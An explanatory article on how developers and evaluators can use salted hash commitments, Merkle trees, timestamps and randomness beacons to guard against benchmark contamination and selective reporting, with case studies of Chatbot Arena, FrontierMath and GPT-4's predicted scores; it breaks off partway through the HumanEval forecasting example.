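# Committing to evaluation sets and forecasts before training to prevent contamination

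## Contamination, commitments, timestamps and public randomness

Committing to an evaluation before training an AI model means fixing a test, a predicted score or a set of scoring rules in advance, and publishing evidence that lets outsiders check later that nobody changed it. This resembles the older practices of preregistration, in which scientists file their hypotheses and analysis plans before they collect data, and cryptographic commitment, in which one party locks in a value without showing it.

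In AI, the practice responds to a problem of trust. Developers of large language models report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The company that reports a score has often picked the benchmark, run the test and assembled the training data. It can publish only its favourable results, change the test after seeing the results, or train the model on the test, by accident or on purpose.

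Contamination occurs when test questions, their answers or close variants get into a model's training data and raise its score. This can easily happen by accident, because developers train on text scraped from the web, which contains benchmarks, their solutions and years of discussion about them.

### How much contamination inflates scores

Measuring the effect requires a second test that is as hard as the first and that no model can have seen. Zhang, Da and colleagues built one at the data company Scale AI, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They started from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. People wrote 1,250 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.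 Crowdworkers who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time; guessing would give 20%.

The first version of the paper reported that some models did up to 13% worse on the new problems. The revised version, for NeurIPS later that year, put the largest drop at 8%, though the higher figure still circulates. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. The gap also tended to be larger for models that assigned the old questions a higher probability, as models that had memorised them would. The relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.32), and Zhang and colleagues thought contamination was probably not the whole explanation.

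GSM1k compared finished models whose training data outsiders could not inspect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead controlled the amount of contamination. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum, and larger models gained more from any given number of copies. The gains came entirely from recall, since performance fell back to that of an uncontaminated model when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. Adding fresh text to the training run diluted the effect, so the effect of a given number of copies depends on how much other text the model trains on. The largest model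 had 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the threshold of 100 copies may not hold for bigger ones.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave recent public base models (models that have only been pretrained on general text) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the official solutions. It reproduced 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval this way, including a typing error in one problem. Marking every reproduced item as wrong cut the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models in the study. The model could perhaps have solved some of those items without having memorized them, so the 16.6-point drop is better read as the part of the score in doubt than as the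 amount of inflation. Under the same correction, base models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost 1.5 points or less.

Companies have begun to drop benchmarks over this. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, in February 2026. As it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every frontier model it probed, its own included, could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. (It had a second reason: many of the tests rejected correct solutions.)

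Contamination can inflate scores without changing rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. Deliberately training a model on the test widened the gap between its original and paraphrased scores by about 19 percentage points. Yet the public models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a correlation of 0.997, apparently because any contamination had raised all their scores about equally. Those models date from around 2024 and earlier. Rankings can still change when one developer's model has absorbed far more of the test than its rivals have, as ERNIE's fall from first to last shows. A stable ranking also does not help a buyer or regulator who needs to know whether a model meets an absolute standard.

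### Hash commitments

The basic tool for committing to a document is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same value, but changing even one comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 value.

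To commit to a document *d*, its author picks a long random string *s*, the salt, and computes

*c* = SHA-256(*s* ‖ *d*)

where ‖ means "followed by". The author publishes *c* and keeps *s* and *d* private. Later the author opens the commitment by publishing *s* and *d*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the two properties that a commitment needs. Hiding means that *c* leaks nothing about the document. Binding means that nobody can feasibly open the same *c* to two different documents.

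The salt is needed for hiding. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will score 62.4% on some benchmark and publishes the unsalted SHA-256 hash of the text "62.4". A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place can take only 1,001 values, so an outsider can hash them all and find the match in a fraction of a second, without inverting SHA-256. Putting the number in a sentence helps little if the sentence is easy to guess. With a random 256-bit salt, the outsider would have to try each of the 1,001 scores with each of 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, which is infeasible. The unsalted hash is still binding, because the forecaster cannot change 62.4 to 71.0 afterwards.

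If the author doesn't fix the length of the salt in advance, they could later match the same hash to either of two forecasts. The string "…a762.4", for example, could be the salt "…a7" followed by the forecast 62.4, or the salt "…a76" followed by the forecast 2.4. Requiring a salt of exactly 64 characters prevents this.

Even when each commitment is sound, a forecaster can also cheat by publishing 1,001 of them under different names, one for each possible score, and opening only the one that turns out to be correct. This works because binding applies to each commitment separately, and forecasters can leave commitments unopened.

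Test sets raise a further practical need, since an evaluator may want to commit to a thousand questions and later reveal only a few. A Merkle tree, which Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026) describe in *PrivaDE*, a protocol for pricing datasets, makes this possible. Take four items. The evaluator hashes each one with its own salt to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, then hashes the pairs:

*h*₁₂ = SHA-256(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)  and  *h*₃₄ = SHA-256(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

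The evaluator hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get the root, and publishes only the root. To open item 3 while keeping items 1, 2 and 4 hidden, the evaluator reveals item 3, its salt, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. A checker computes *h*₃ from the item and its salt, hashes it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, then hashes *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ and checks that the result equals the root.

The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so opening one question out of a thousand takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The tree fixes positions as well as contents, so the evaluator cannot present a different question as number 3. Each item needs its own salt because opening item 3 exposes *h*₄, and if item 4 were only the answer to a multiple-choice question, an outsider could recover it from an unsalted hash in four or five guesses.

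### Timestamps

A commitment does not prove when it was made. If a laboratory shows a hash and says it computed the value in March, a reader can verify that the hash matches the document but not the date. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of a language model tuned for longevity research, gives the SHA-256 hash of its preregistration and says its researchers froze the plan at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026. It also notes that the time comes from a private repository and that no independent party recorded it, so the hash only lets a reader check a copy of the plan. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, acknowledges the same weakness in its registrations, and for one experiment the team first stored the registration together with the result. Software repositories record a time for every change, but they take it from the user's own computer, which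 the user can set to any date.

The author still needs a witness to when the hash existed. One option is a time-stamp authority, which follows the protocol in the RFC Editor's *RFC 3161*, an internet standard. The author sends the authority the hash, but not the document, and the authority returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. The signature is evidence that the document existed before that time, for anyone who trusts the authority's clock and believes that it has guarded its signing key. An authority that colluded with the author could sign a false date.

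OpenTimestamps reduces that trust by using Bitcoin, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain. Bitcoin Institute's *Peter Todd announces OpenTimestamps* (2016) outlines the system, which Todd, a programmer, announced in September 2016. Public servers collect hashes from many users, join them in a Merkle tree, and place the root in a single Bitcoin transaction. Each user keeps the path from their hash to the root and on to the header of the Bitcoin block. Because one transaction can serve any number of users, the service can be free and require no registration (OpenTimestamps, *A timestamping proof standard*). Forging an old date would require rewriting the ledger from that point on. A block's stated time can be off by an hour or two, but that hardly matters for training runs that last weeks or months.

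*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) combines these pieces in its advice on disputes over who owns a model. Such disputes require the same things as commitments to evaluation sets and forecasts: a binding and hiding commitment with a random salt, a single agreed way of encoding the document, an independent timestamp, and a testing rule that the claimant fixes before seeing the model in question.

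### Randomness beacons

A timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain date. A file with a timestamp from June may have been written in June or ten years earlier. Proving that it was written no earlier than a given date requires including a fact that nobody could have known before then, the way a kidnapper's photograph includes that day's newspaper.

A randomness beacon is a public service that issues signed, timestamped random numbers on a schedule. Mell, Kelsey and Shook (2019), in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, define a beacon by three properties: nobody outside the beacon can predict the next number, it never releases a number before its stated time, and it issues only one number for each time. All three researchers worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known beacon, the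 NIST Beacon. An author who copies the latest number into a document before hashing the document shows that the finished file is no older than that number. A timestamp on the hash then shows that the file is no newer than the timestamp.

The bracket applies only to the finished file, so a laboratory can paste this morning's beacon value at the top of a test it wrote last year. A stronger result requires content that itself depends on the random number. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, do this for a test of quantum computers. They compute the challenge from the hash of the latest block on a public ledger, so nobody could have prepared it in advance, and they require the answer to appear on the same ledger within a time limit. A third party can later confirm when the challenge became available and when the answer appeared. The same method could work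 for arithmetic problems whose numbers come from a beacon, but not for essay questions or software bugs.

Beacons can also pick test items from a larger set so that neither side chooses them. Here the operator's honesty matters more. The NIST Beacon has a single operator, and Mell and colleagues point out that this operator, or anyone who broke into the machine, could predict and influence future values. Ledger hashes can be manipulated too, because a group of miners (the participants who compete to add blocks) can discard a block whose hash they dislike and try for another. This can bias the selection of items, though it doesn't help anyone fake an earliest date.

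One remedy is to combine contributions from several parties. Alice and Bob each commit to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them into one. Without the commitments, whoever went second could pick a number to force the outcome. Even with them, Alice can wait for Bob to reveal his number, work out the result, and, if she doesn't like it, claim that a computer failure destroyed hers. Some systems therefore require participants to post a deposit that they forfeit if they fail to reveal. Mell and colleagues propose a chain in which each number is the hash of the next. Once Alice has published the first number, the rest are fixed, and she can regenerate the whole chain from a backup of the last one, so she can't use a lost number as an excuse.

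The drand network instead divides a signing key among several organisations. A set minimum of them must cooperate to produce each random value, which anyone can check against the group's public key. A few absent or dishonest members cannot stop the series or influence its values. Only a group large enough to reach the minimum could secretly compute values ahead of time.

### The order of events

Put together, these tools support a test that runs in a fixed sequence:

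1. **Commit.** The evaluator publishes a Merkle root for the test items, and the forecaster a salted hash of the predicted score. Both also fix the rules: the harness (the software and settings that put items to the model and score its answers), the number of attempts, and the exact future beacon value that will select the items. Every commitment gets an independent timestamp.
2. **Train.** The developer trains the model.
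3. **Freeze.** The developer publishes a hash of the finished model's weights, so that any later change shows.
4. **Draw.** The beacon releases the value named in step 1, after the freeze, and the rules turn it into a list of items.
5. **Test.** The evaluator runs the drawn items through the harness.
6. **Open.** The evaluator and the forecaster publish the documents and salts behind their commitments, and anyone can recompute the hashes.

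Most of the protection comes from the order of the steps. If the test items were drawn before the model was frozen, the developer could train the model on them. If the evaluator set the rules after the test, it could try several harnesses and keep the one with the most flattering result. The forecast has to be made before training starts because predicting the result is much easier after watching the first half of the run. The items are revealed last because the next model may train on them once they are public.

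The hard part in practice is showing that the commitment came before training. A timestamp shows when the commitment was made, but there is no comparable record of when training began. Developers seldom announce it, and outsiders generally see only the release, months later, so a commitment made before the release may still have come after most of the training.

Training also happens in stages. Developers assemble data before pretraining, then tune the model in post-training on conversations, worked solutions and practice tasks, sometimes through several releases. A commitment to a test made in March might come after pretraining has started but before most of the post-training, and the test can leak at either stage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes signs of leakage during post-training in the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot. While working on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench,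 a benchmark of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading code. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1 task. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are suggestive rather than exact.

Comparing dates after the fact does not establish the claim. When Xiao and Cheng tried to sort 12 models into those that could have seen a benchmark and those that could not, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model in the second group, because nearly all the models were newer than the tests. A developer could offer better evidence by deriving the model's random starting weights from a fresh beacon value, which would show that the run began no earlier than the value's release. But that would persuade only someone able to verify that training began from those weights. Without such proof, the defensible claim is narrower and tied to an event outsiders can date, such as "before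 the developer published the hash of the final weights".

### Fixing a test and keeping it secret

Even reliable timestamps don't prevent a laboratory from training a model on its own test questions. Suppose a laboratory writes 500 questions, publishes their Merkle root and timestamps it. It then trains a model on all 500, freezes the weights and uses a public randomness beacon to select 100 of the questions for the test. The model scores 98%, and the laboratory reveals everything. All the hashes and dates are correct, but the score is worthless as a measure of ability.

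A commitment hides the test from outsiders but not from the laboratory, which already has it. Luck and colleagues showed how far audit scores can exceed scores on fresh questions in a related setting, where a company uses cryptography to prove to an auditor that its model is accurate. They played a company that knew the audit questions before it settled on a model. By tailoring the training data, they produced a model that scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh questions of the same kind, even though the commitments and proofs all worked as designed.

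To prevent contamination, an evaluator must either keep the questions secret from the people who train the model or use questions that did not exist during training. Committing early to a test that is not secret is, if anything, a disadvantage. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, argue that any test set that exists before training begins is potentially exposed, and the earlier an evaluator writes the questions, the longer they have to leak. An early commitment does protect against a different abuse, in which an evaluator rewrites the test after seeing how the model did.

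Keeping questions secret and writing fresh ones both have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but to test commercial models they had to send the questions to the companies' servers. They could say only that they believed companies do not usually train on such traffic. In case they were wrong, they held back a few more problems that they had not sent to any model. Fresh questions take a lot of work to produce, and they may differ in difficulty from the ones they replace. Zhang and colleagues began with 2,108 problems and ended up with 1,250. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, which suggests that GSM1k was a little easier and that the measured drops, if anything, understate the inflation.

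A commitment is most useful when a test is secret, because outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator has removed awkward questions, changed the answer key in a client's favour or swapped in an easier set. If the evaluator publishes a root at the start and later releases the test, outsiders can check for all of these changes. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by the end of 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-source models reached 95% on it. A hash could have shown that the released problems were the original ones, but it could not have guaranteed their release.

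## Scores chosen after the fact: Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath

A developer can publish a misleading score without training on the test questions. It can run many tests or models and report only the favourable results, which is called selective disclosure. It can also switch to another version, subset or configuration of the test after seeing the results, which is called benchmark swapping. Two disputes in 2025 concerned such choices. At Chatbot Arena, companies privately tested many models and made only one model's score public. At FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the company that announced a record score also owned the problems. An outside test of the released model later produced a much lower score.

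### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. It opened in May 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors keep supplying new requests, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak, an advantage LMArena stressed in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their games. If models A and B have ratings *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ, then

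P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes. The method assumes that the results it receives are a fair sample of how each model performs.

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing broke this assumption. A company could see how all its variants scored and release the best one, without the other scores becoming public. The researchers sampled the site's contests between January and March 2025 and counted each company's unnamed models. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 and the startup Reka had one. They found none from academic laboratories.

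They also tried the method themselves with models from Cohere, an AI company that employed several of them and competes on the leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

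In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected much of the criticism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was statistical noise.

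That last point is correct, but the criticism still applies, because a company that enters identical models and keeps the highest score benefits from this noise. The important question is how much this raises its score.

### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose a company enters *N* equally good variants. Each measured score is the true rating plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that one error falls below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*), so the chance that all *N* fall below it is Φ(*x*)ᴺ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, whose average is

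σ × ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*x*

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For *N* = 27 the integral comes to 2.00. The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore score about two standard deviations above their true rating. A single variant has roughly a 2% chance of being that lucky. Among 27 variants, the chance that at least one will be is 46%.

Converting this into rating points requires a value for σ. After *n* votes between evenly matched models, the measured win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near a 50% win rate, one rating point changes the win rate by about 0.144 percentage points. Dividing the standard error by this change gives σ ≈ 347/√*n* points, if there are no ties and the opponents' ratings are well established.

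| Equally good variants | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain at 1,000 votes each | Gain at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues got much larger figures from simulations. One version of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its detailed account. By the formula above, those gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, well above what voting noise would produce. LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and the inconsistency between the two figures supports the complaint.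 Picking the best of several variants clearly inflates the score, but the 100-point figure is poor evidence of how much.

When the variants differ in ability, as they usually do, a wider spread is plausible and part of the winner's lead is real. If ability varies among the variants as much as the measurement noise does, half of the lead is real and half is luck. LMArena considers the real half a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. It also argues that the lucky half disappears as visitors cast new votes after the release. This is true in the long run, but the correction is slow. If the site keeps the old votes and adds an equal number of new ones, the bias only halves, and by then the company has already publicized its launch score.

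New votes don't correct for a model that suits Arena's visitors better than it suits other people. Companies that test models on Arena also receive the requests that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers tuned a model on a mixture containing more Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose by as much as 112% in relative terms. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by a language model instead of by human votes. The experiment shows that a developer can train for the kind of request that Arena visitors make, but not how far this would move a model on the live leaderboard.

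### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

On 8 April 2025, three weeks before the paper came out, LMArena issued a statement about Meta's Llama 4 models, which had launched a few days earlier. Meta's announcement said that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, but the version people could download was a different one. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced LMArena's statement on his blog and quoted Meta's announcement.

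LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clear it had customised the ranked model, an experimental version, to please human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and added the downloadable version to the site. AiNews reported that the downloadable version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Style probably explains some of the difference between the two versions' rankings, since Meta described the experimental one as "optimized for conversationality".

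Meta may not have broken any written rule. Heise noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to tighten the rules.

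### Committing to a list of candidates

Private testing and the Maverick episode need slightly different commitments. For private testing, the company would commit to a list of candidate models. Before any voting, it would publish a salted hash of each candidate's weights and settings, with an independent timestamp, and Arena would refuse to test any model not on the list. Outsiders could then count the candidates. If 27 hashes preceded a release, a reader could look up the expected gain from luck in the table above and lower the score accordingly.

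The list works only if Arena enforces it. Otherwise a company could publish 27 separate lists and open only one, like the forecaster with 1,001 predictions. Arena is well placed to prevent this because it already knows which company is behind every unnamed model. If readers trusted its count, Arena could skip the hashes and publish the number of variants each company had tested.

A published hash of the ranked Maverick model would have let anyone hash the downloaded weights and see that they did not match. The check is weaker for closed models, which run on the company's own servers, because Arena receives only their answers, and a hash cannot prove which weights produced an answer. The commitment would also need to cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, because a chattier prompt can change the votes even if the weights stay the same.

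Advance commitments would not have changed what the visitors liked. If Meta had published the hash of its conversational Maverick in advance and then released that exact model, 1417 would have been a legitimate score for it, but still a poor guide to its programming skill. Publishing a list of candidates would also not give a small laboratory the money to train 27 of them.

Arena has since adopted some of these protections as rules. In its 2025 reply, it promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had gathered 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) applies the rule to any model that a company tested anonymously and then released, but requires only "enough" new votes. It also requires a company whose model is ranked shortly before general release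 to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the score if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score. It also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from voting, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had stopped appearing without an announcement, compared with 47 that the site had listed.

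These rules address the Maverick problem fairly directly, although the written confirmation is a promise that outsiders cannot check. They leave private testing largely unchanged. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the later version of the policy, still lets companies test multiple variants before release, receive the results privately, and withdraw variants. It does not require publishing how many they tried.

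### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

The FrontierMath benchmark had a different weakness. In November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced it in *FrontierMath* as a set of hundreds of new, unpublished problems that would take specialists hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. A computer could check each answer, and a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing it. The best models of the time solved under 2% of the problems.

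Epoch AI did not disclose in its first announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work. It needed OpenAI's permission to do so and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch published the full terms in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch acknowledged that its agreement with OpenAI had allowed it to tell them this.

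Epoch staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. OpenAI denied having trained on FrontierMath or used it to guide the development of o3. No evidence has emerged that this was false, but outsiders could not check it. The set of 50 held-out problems could not be used as a check at first, because Epoch was still preparing it in January 2025, a month after OpenAI published its score. Epoch's project lead said he believed OpenAI's report, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on the held-out problems.

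The dispute was partly over what "held out" meant. A thread from the o3 launch, which Zvi reproduced in *o3 oh my*, described the FrontierMath problems as held out and strongly guaranteed to be uncontaminated. OpenAI may well have kept them out of its training data, but it had access to them, so the guarantee depended on its own conduct.

### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. On 18 April 2025, after the model's public release, Epoch published its own result of about 10%, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI's o3*. The scores probably differed because they came from different tests of different models, though many readers took the gap as a sign that the first score was false.

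OpenAI and Epoch AI tested o3 on different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that OpenAI used the 180 problems in the version of 26 November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from the version of 28 February 2025. This difference can explain only part of the gap in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 45 problems were still in the later set and o3 had solved only those, it would have scored about 16%.

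The amount of computing also differed. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025), meaning that the model used far more computation on each problem than it would for a normal user. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and make repeated attempts. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched what Epoch later found, as BusinessGhana noted in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, but the higher figure became the headline.

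Finally, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for use in products. It also said every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. Nobody has published a comparison that changes one factor at a time, so it is impossible to say how many of the 15 points each factor accounts for.

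A commitment would have helped here by tying the score to a full description of the test. Before the run, OpenAI would have fixed the version of the problems, the scaffold, the compute limit, the number of attempts and a hash of the model. Epoch could have published a Merkle root for each version, so that nobody could later present one set of problems as another. It would then have been clear that the April result was a second measurement under different conditions. If OpenAI had also named its main setting in advance, it could not have chosen afterward whether to emphasize 10% or 25%.

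None of this would have changed who owned the problems or who could read them, so a sceptic would have had the same reason to worry about training on them. Earlier disclosure would have required a different contract.

### FrontierMath's held-out set and later versions

Epoch did build its held-out set, and it later divided the benchmark into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) gives the number of non-public problems and solutions that OpenAI had at that point. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 problems and the solutions to 237, and only Epoch held the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions.

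OpenAI has the solutions to only some FrontierMath problems, which allows a direct test for contamination. If its models had learned from those solutions, they should do worse on the other problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, but in Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

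The result is only mildly reassuring because Tiers 1–3 have just 53 held-out solutions. Chance could plausibly explain a gap of less than about 15 percentage points, so a real boost of five or ten points could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems and could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them. The 20 withheld problems in Tier 4 protect better against that, but, like GSM1k, they still pass through a company's servers whenever Epoch tests a closed model.

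Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Its spot checks at launch had suggested about 5%. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that all models' scores rose while their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

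A commitment that forbade any change to the test would have preserved all those errors. Evaluators need to be able to correct a benchmark, but they might make corrections selectively after seeing which models they help. In January 2026, for example, Epoch fixed the wording of one Tier 4 problem and retested only the models that had already scored above 10% on that tier. This was a sensible way to save money, but it could raise only the stronger models' scores. Readers can see this because Epoch keeps a dated log of its changes, which also records a tenfold increase in November 2025 in the amount of text a model may process per problem. An evaluator could strengthen such a log by timestamping a hash of each version of the benchmark and publishing scores on both the old and new versions whenever it makes a correction.

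Epoch has arranged access differently for its newer benchmarks. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check answers to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved research questions, and commits to offering that access uniformly, with no exclusive buyer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026, which models must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. No solutions were known when Epoch chose these problems, so no sponsor could hold them and no model could have memorised them, though this protection ends for each problem once somebody publishes a solution.

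## Predicted scores put on record: GPT-4 and later forecasts

A developer can commit in advance to a predicted score as well as to a test. Outsiders can then compare the model's result with the prediction, and a score far above the prediction needs an explanation. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-4 in 2023 but kept the record private. Outside researchers have since published forecasts that anyone can check.

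### Predicting GPT-4's loss

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how poorly it does this, so a lower loss is better. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers spend more computing power, or compute, on training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is the training compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that OpenAI estimated from smaller models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

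OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It gave no values for the constants, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose three small models, with 1/100,000,000, 1/1,000,000 and 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, have losses of 4.2, 2.6 and 1.8, and the best-fitting curve has *c* = 1.0. The three losses exceed this floor by 3.2, 1.6 and 0.8, so the excess halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-4 is two more hundredfold increases away, so its excess should be 0.2 and its loss 1.2.

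The predicted loss depends heavily on the formula. A forecaster who left out the floor and extended the trend from the last two models would predict a loss of 0.86. Anyone free to choose the formula after seeing the result could make a poor prediction look good, so a registration needs to include the formula.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss "shortly after the run started, without use of any partial results", and reported that the prediction was highly accurate. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. This was a sensible precaution against contamination, since a web scrape is unlikely to pick up a company's private code, but it also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could measure GPT-4's loss on the same text.

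### Predicting GPT-4's programming ability

Loss says little about whether a model can write a working program. OpenAI therefore also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests for the solutions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass those tests. On any one problem the pass rate can fall as models get larger, but OpenAI found a fairly regular pattern when it averaged over a group of problems *P*:

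−E*ₚ*[log(pass rate)] = α*C*⁻ᵏ

The left-hand side is the average of the logarithms of the pass rates on each problem, with the sign changed. The constants α and *k* are positive, so as compute grows the quantity shrinks towards zero, which would mean a perfect pass rate.

Averaging logarithms gives a different result from averaging pass rates. If a model passes one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, its ordinary average is 26%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. Suppose this logarithmic average corresponds to a pass rate of 0.25% for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute and 5% for a model with a thousandth. The negative logarithms are 5.99 and 3.00, so a thousandfold increase in compute halves the value. If the trend continues, another thousandfold increase, to GPT-4's compute, would bring it to 1.50, which corresponds to a pass rate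 of 22%.

The logarithm of zero is infinite, so OpenAI had to restrict the analysis to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

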